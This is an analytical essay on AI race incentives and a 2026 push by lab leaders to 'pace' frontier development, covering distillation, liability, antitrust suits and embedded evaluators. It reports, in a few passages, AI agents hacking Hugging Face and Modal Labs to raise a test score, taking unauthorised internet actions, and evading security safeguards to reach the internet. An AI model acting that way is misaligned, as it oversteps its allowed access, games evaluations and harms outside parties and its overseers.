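A company that has fallen behind can learn from the leader's model through distillation. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This is cheaper than working everything out alone, because the leader has already paid for much of the research and computing behind the answers.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's argument that catching up is easier than pulling ahead because each further improvement at the frontier takes more computing power and data. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also helps companies that are behind, and some have already been accused of doing it through ordinary paid access. Stealing a model would save even more, but it is a more realistic option for a government than for a company that wants to sell the result legally.

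Copying still requires skill and equipment, as Microsoft found when it tried to reproduce BERT. Distillation also works only as well as the questions and answers it uses. A leader can restrict access to its model or hide how the model reasons.

Cheap copying reduces the value of being first, so companies have less reason to take risks to win the race. But it also reduces the reward for expensive research, which is the problem Arrow described. And if a follower copies the leader's abilities but not its safeguards, the public gets a second powerful model that is less safe.

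Delaying a release for safety testing should take less away from a company's lead over rivals that rely on distillation, because they cannot copy a model until they can use it. If the leader spends two more months on testing, those rivals have to wait two more months too. The leader can still fall behind a rival that is building an equally good model on its own, and most of the companies in this race have at least one such rival.

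### Customers, courts and insurers

Mark Zuckerberg argues that customers and legal liability already push companies to be careful. Han and colleagues' model can represent part of this pressure as the chance that a developer is caught behaving unsafely and loses a round's income. In the model, that threat deters unsafe behaviour well when steady income matters most, but it has almost no effect when a huge prize is close, because one round's income is trivial by comparison.

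Zuckerberg's arguments give Meta reasons both to race and to slow down. If missing superintelligence would hurt the company as much as he suggests when he defends its spending, the threat of losing some customers is a weak reason for caution.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) describes a model in which news coverage damages the reputation of companies that behave badly. Coverage can make developers safer, but not if the information is unreliable or if either getting it or ensuring safety costs too much. The reports about Muse's security problems met the condition about access because anyone could read them, but the public has a much harder time learning about a risky test inside a lab.

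Liability has a similar limit, because a company can pay only as much as it has. One specialist in Saeri and colleagues' study pointed out that a developer could make trillions of dollars from very powerful AI but would never pay for causing human extinction, an incentive the specialist described as "privatized profits but socialized harms". Liability is better suited to smaller accidents, where the victims can sue and the company can afford to pay them.

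Another specialist proposed that developers jointly own an insurance company. Joint ownership would give them a financial reason to monitor one another, and the insurer could set minimum standards and pay for shared safety research. All of them would want to avoid an accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which turned many Americans against nuclear power. The idea depends on the most careless developers joining.

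### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. One of their reasons that applies directly to companies is that much safety research aims to find out whether a model is dangerous. The findings are useful only if the developer can then delay or stop, so a company that feels it has to release the model anyway gains little from them.

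Faster development also gives researchers less time to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and can use them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this helps with technical problems, but argue that it doesn't help with slow work such as passing laws or negotiating agreements.

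They start from a standard account of the race, in which two competitors get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. To account for the added danger, they lower each competitor's payoff from 2 to 1 when both race. That outcome is now worse for both, but each competitor still does better by racing, whatever the other does.

The argument therefore depends on their doubts that a lead would last. Suppose a company that races alone gets 2.5 instead of 4, because its rival soon catches up or the AI it built in a hurry causes damage. Each company then does best by doing whatever its rival does. With these invented numbers, a company should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too.

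## September 2026: several AI leaders call for a slower pace

If companies hold back only when they expect their rivals to do the same, a public promise from those rivals could change what they do. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the AI industry to slow, but not stop, the growth in frontier models' capabilities. He called this pacing, and by that night the leaders of three competing labs had agreed with him. By December Anthropic and OpenAI had each delayed something that mattered to them, but the labs still had no common limit and the industry's spending plans had barely changed.

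### A breach, a petition and a resignation

The word "pacing" came from the labs' own staff. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI research. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic signed it. Dawn Song, whom Meta had hired weeks earlier, added a comment in support.

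That summer, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Modal Labs, a cloud-computing company. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Sam Altman later said the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

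*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had temporarily stopped some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Its agents, like OpenAI's, had taken unauthorised action on the internet during tests. Both companies had already paused some work before anyone proposed that they slow down together.

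On 8 September, the day Meta launched Muse, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and they were "gambling with our lives". His first post had 172 million views by the time *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced it.

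Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. Outsiders can't check what his colleagues told him, but the July statement shows that many people at the labs shared at least some of his concern.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should advance. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face breach. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

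Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any serious way, so there was little dangerous behaviour to study. Current models do show such behaviour, and he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

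Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each lab. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes them as having offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its rivals did.

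The evaluators are also meant to make other agreements possible. A lab that promises to slow down could keep training in secret, and its rivals would have no way of knowing, but an evaluator with an employee's access could notice.

The next step is for labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this would need government support, because competitors cannot legally agree on everything they might want to.

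The last step is an agreement between states, including China. Amodei thought the easiest version would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

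### How much time the lead over China allows

A condition of the plan is that American labs should not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects. If that lead is eight months and Chinese labs keep going at their present speed, American labs that stopped completely would use it up in eight months. If they went a quarter slower instead, they would lose three months of the lead each year, so it would last two years and eight months. Either way, they would gain eight months in total for safety work.

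Amodei hoped for a year or two, which is more than a lead of eight months can provide. To get that much time, the US would have to increase its lead or persuade China to slow down as well. Increasing the lead is one reason he supports export controls on chips. Chinese labs might also slow down without an agreement if they depend on copying American models, since the models they copy would arrive later.

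In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities the lead refers to, how large it has to be, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination. These questions also matter for the plan itself, because without an agreed way to measure the lead, any company that wants to speed up can argue that the lead has run out.

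### Who agreed

Altman wrote within hours that he agreed on the need for pacing and that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." Grech (2026) points out in *Dario Is Right* that Musk gave up nothing by writing this. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were also in favour. Hassabis had given up day-to-day control of DeepMind a month earlier, so his support committed the lab less firmly than Altman's committed OpenAI.

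Microsoft had commercial reasons to favour a slower pace. It owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its own models would have time to catch up with the leading ones. Parekh's summary of who had taken sides includes nobody from Amazon. Amazon's interests are more divided, because it owns part of Anthropic but has also built data centres on the assumption that the labs will keep buying more computing power.

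President Trump rejected the idea almost at once. Grech reports that he described pacing as an advantage for China and on 14 September called the premise a "sick conspiracy". By early October, however, companies had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Auton AI News' *This Week in AI* (2026) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI among the accord's backers, and Anthropic also signed it. The promise is close to Amodei's first step, but an outside auditor may have far less access than an employee.

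### The case against a coordinated slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg replied on 15 September that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. In support, he mainly cited customers, legal liability and Meta's delay of Muse. He also advised devoting "the significant majority of compute" to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026).

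This is an alternative to a speed limit, because a lab that uses fewer chips for research will probably improve its models more slowly. But devoting a "significant majority" of computing to users still leaves a lot for research. If Meta devoted 70 per cent of its infrastructure to its users, the other 30 per cent of this year's capital spending would be about $42 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $22 billion a year on all its computing. Buying equipment and renting it are not directly comparable, but Meta could clearly keep its promise and still run a very large research programme.

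Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies are racing to buy, said at a conference the same day that the choice between speed and safety is a false one. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports him saying that a company should pause if it finds its product unsafe, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". That works for a fault that a company can find and fix before it causes harm, but less well for recursive self-improvement, where Amodei fears that a lab might not notice the problem in time.

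David Sacks, an investor who advised the Trump White House on AI, had gone further in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning it was scaring people into supporting rules that would hold back its competitors. Expensive safety requirements would be easier for Anthropic to meet than for a small start-up. But Amodei's limits are aimed at frontier labs, and a rule against building the next model too quickly would restrict a leading lab more than a company far behind it.

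Some people who want regulation were just as suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit on everyone's speed would help preserve that lead. Karpf concludes that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, objects to Anthropic's basic strategy. Amodei thinks a successful, careful lab can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this tactic but suspects some candidates name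 a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. More importantly, he argues that Anthropic's success also speeds up the race to superintelligence, and that this does more harm than good if even its best safety practices are inadequate.

Nearly everyone in this debate took the position that suited their business, though that does not make any of them wrong. OpenAI is a partial exception, because it agreed to pacing even though it trailed Anthropic in September. Meta had the most to gain from staying out, since a company that is behind catches up fastest if the leaders slow down while it keeps going.

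### The antitrust problem

American law lets a company slow down on its own for any reason, but the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If several labs agreed to release weaker models, or to release them later, a court might treat them as a cartel restricting its output.

Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let labs discuss safety limits. Altman welcomed the idea of federal standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

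Three days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including what Amodei and Altman had said about a waiver.

The subscribers have a difficult case because they need to show that the companies made an agreement, and the US Supreme Court decided in 2007 that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough to suggest one. Agreeing with a rival on social media goes beyond similar behaviour but is not a deal with terms. The companies' best defence may be that they kept releasing new models, which would also show that their promises had little effect.

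A real agreement would be harder to defend, even with a good safety argument. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, cheap engineering endangers the public. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was unsafe. An AI lab could argue that the agreement was a safety standard, which courts treat more leniently, but a limit on how fast every lab may improve its products looks much more like the engineers' ban.

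Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, published an argument that legal uncertainty, whether justified or not, already discourages labs from cooperating on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. A leading AI company has said it expects it would slow down or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same, but arranging that could break the law.

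Many other forms of cooperation are less risky. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise concerns. Each lab can decide on its own to admit outside evaluators. Competitors can generally lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict them all.

Labs might therefore need an antitrust exemption mainly for limits on the speed of progress. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse and proposes a structure for safety talks without one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could settle the easier cases, but it would not protect a company from a private lawsuit as a law could.

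### The plan to test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic had tested some of each other's models in 2025 and published the results. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had come close to a more formal arrangement. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of that report, says the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding contract earlier in the year. Each company would have tested models the other had already released, and neither would have kept the other's data.

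The evidence that the plan collapsed is weaker. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a summary by The AI Daily Brief, which said the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". The word "neared" in The Information's headline fits this account, but the Chinese headline describes the talks as still under way. The companies probably did not sign, though nobody has publicly established why.

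Liability is a more plausible reason than distillation, which Ehsan suggests the labs may have feared. If a rival warned a lab in writing about a danger and the lab kept selling the model anyway, people harmed by the model could use the warning in court. Musk, who had floated a similar idea, said the liability "would be enormous". He meant that this would make testing work, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against it. The distillation explanation is not very convincing because the plan covered only models that paying customers could already query.

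The lost safety benefit was probably modest, because testing a released model can lead to a fix but comes too late to affect the decision to release it. But Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months".

### Did anyone slow down?

Anthropic has taken the clearest step. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described the steps Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. It planned to spend at least six weeks improving the models' alignment and protection against theft, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied. More than 100 technical staff, including some senior capabilities leaders,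 were moving to safety and security.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard the delay is a real sacrifice, and Anthropic said no incident had forced it. But six weeks is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes pacing will provide.

OpenAI's delays were mostly responses to things going wrong. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra that month. These pauses delayed OpenAI's work just as a planned slowdown would, but Huang would have recommended them too. They show that OpenAI will stop when it finds a problem, but not that it will leave time to look for others.

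Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the wait to safety concerns. Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

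The length of the wait matters if models start to improve each other very quickly. If developers have to wait before using each new model to build the next, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds of improvement a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. Major new models now come months apart, and researchers can use the previous model while they wait, so a 14-day wait will probably slow Anthropic very little.

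Google has gone in the other direction, although DeepMind's founder supported Amodei in September. Constantin points out that the day before Amodei published his second essay, DeepMind credited Gemini's recent leap partly to AI that helps to improve AI, the process Amodei wants to limit.

The companies kept releasing new models and competing on price. Google released its Gemini 4 models and Meta released Muse Wonder. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by November, about two months after it held back GPT-6.1. Auton AI News reported that Anthropic had cut the price of its mid-range Sonnet model by a third. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and some launches were delayed. But its Claude Fable 5.2 was available in November, so the pause either began later or did not cover every model. Most of these models were probably well into development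 before September, so their release is a poor test of whether the labs have slowed down since.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR showed some independence within three weeks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

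However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to keep out details that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to report its main conclusions and to say where the missing evidence mattered. Competition still limits what evaluators can tell the public, and rivals who want proof that Anthropic is slowing down will mostly have to trust METR's conclusions.

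Anthropic's other large evaluation partner is Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the labs. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way yet to pay for independent evaluation.

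The four largest spenders kept their plans for more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, apart from a small reduction caused by supplier delays. Amodei's plan limits how quickly models improve, not how many customers they serve, so this spending does not by itself break any promise. But the companies are buying enough computing power to speed up again whenever they choose.

OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Waiting could be costly for a company with such large bills, though OpenAI may have had other reasons to wait. Anthropic went public in November and raised about $80 billion.

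Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, to $98.85, after it announced a six-week delay to its next model. The delay may have been too short to worry investors, or they may have valued the attention to security. Either way, Anthropic can't use this episode to argue that the stock market makes delays impossible.

### Whether Meta's refusal ended the idea

Fortune argued in October that Meta's refusal had ended any hope of a slower pace. The argument has some force, because a large company that refuses to slow down makes it harder for the others to hold back. Meta has the money to exploit any pause, and its leader had publicly rejected coordination.

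But the leading labs had some room to slow down without Meta overtaking them, because Muse Wonder was well behind Claude Fable 5.2. If Meta needed six months to catch up, they could slow down by several months before it passed them. Their more immediate problem was competition with one another, since Google and OpenAI were much closer to Anthropic, and Google was speeding up despite Hassabis's support for a slower pace. Anthropic announced its longest planned delay after Fortune had declared the idea of slowing down dead.

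Fortune was closer to the truth about a voluntary agreement among all the large companies. But even if Zuckerberg had said yes, Trump's opposition and the antitrust risk would have made one difficult. Amodei seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In his second essay, he asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing, resident evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and pacing of the frontier. Such a law would also bind Meta, and companies wouldn't need an antitrust waiver to obey it.

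Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay the same day. They proposed shared safety standards and an adjustable limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Lawmakers would find such a limit much harder to write into law than a waiting period, because there is no agreed scale for intelligence.
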